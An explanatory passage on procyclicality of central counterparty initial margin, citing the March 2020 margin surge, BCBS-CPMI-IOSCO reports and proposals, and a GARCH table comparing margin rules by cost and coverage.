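In many derivatives markets, a *central counterparty* (CCP) stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade. It collects *initial margin*, a deposit meant to cover the losses it could suffer while closing out a defaulting member's positions. The main part of this deposit is in effect an upper prediction limit for the loss. If the CCP calculates this limit from current volatility, members must find more cash or other collateral just as markets become turbulent. Regulators call this *procyclicality*.

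A large example occurred in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached financial markets. The initial margin that CCPs required rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March. The increase was 62% for exchange-traded derivatives and over 300% for shares, but only about 20% for interest-rate swaps and currency products. These figures come from *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), a joint report by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS), the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the securities regulators' organisation IOSCO.

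The earlier *Review of margining practices* (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2022) attributes most of the rise to market volatility and the models' reaction to it, and a smaller part to changes in trading. At the same time, daily payments to settle losses that had already occurred rose from around $25 billion to a peak of $140 billion. A less responsive margin model would not have reduced those payments, because they don't depend on any forecast.

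By comparison, margin on trades that did not go through a CCP stayed relatively stable for a given portfolio despite similar volatility in the main underlying markets, probably because the standard model is designed to be conservative. The harm from rising margin is harder to establish. More than half of the clients surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash, and clients generally avoided selling assets in a hurry, but BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO attribute this partly to central banks' support for funding markets.

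The GARCH example shows what a CCP gives up by making margin steadier. Suppose the CCP wants to cover 99% of one-day losses, and the next-day variance rises from 0.5 to 3.

| Margin rule | Margin, calm | Margin, turbulent | Increase | Coverage, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current volatility | 1.64 | 4.03 | 145% | 99% |
| Current volatility, with long-run volatility as a minimum | 2.33 | 4.03 | 73% | 99% |
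| Average of current and long-run variance | 2.01 | 3.29 | 63% | 97% |
| Fixed at long-run volatility | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0% | 91% |
| Fixed at turbulent volatility | 4.03 | 4.03 | 0% | 99% |

A fixed margin based on long-run volatility avoids the sudden demand for collateral but leaves the CCP exposed when a default may be most likely. A fixed margin that is also safe in turbulent markets requires members to post almost two and a half times as much collateral in calm ones. Setting a minimum for a margin that varies with volatility halves the increase when markets become turbulent, without reducing coverage, but requires 41% more margin in calm markets. The best rule depends on how the cost of idle collateral compares with the cost of raising it in a crisis, which the interval score does not measure.

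International standards favour steadier margin but do not require it to be unconditional. The 2012 principles for financial market infrastructures call for "relatively stable and conservative margin requirements" to the extent practicable and prudent. The 2025 proposals by BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO ask each CCP to assess responsiveness alongside coverage and cost, and to disclose the tools it uses to limit procyclicality. They also call for simulators that members can use to calculate their margin under stress and prepare for increases. The proposals set no universal limit on how fast margin may rise, although about 40% of the CCPs surveyed had set their own.

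The standard measure of responsiveness will compare the largest increases in margin over 1 and 20 business days with changes in volatility. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin* (2025), which summarises the consultation, reports that respondents who ranked coverage, cost and responsiveness all put coverage first. CPMI-IOSCO's *consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures to implement initial margin proposals* (2026) sets out draft changes that would add the proposals for CCPs to existing guidance and disclosure standards, with comments due by 30 June 2026.
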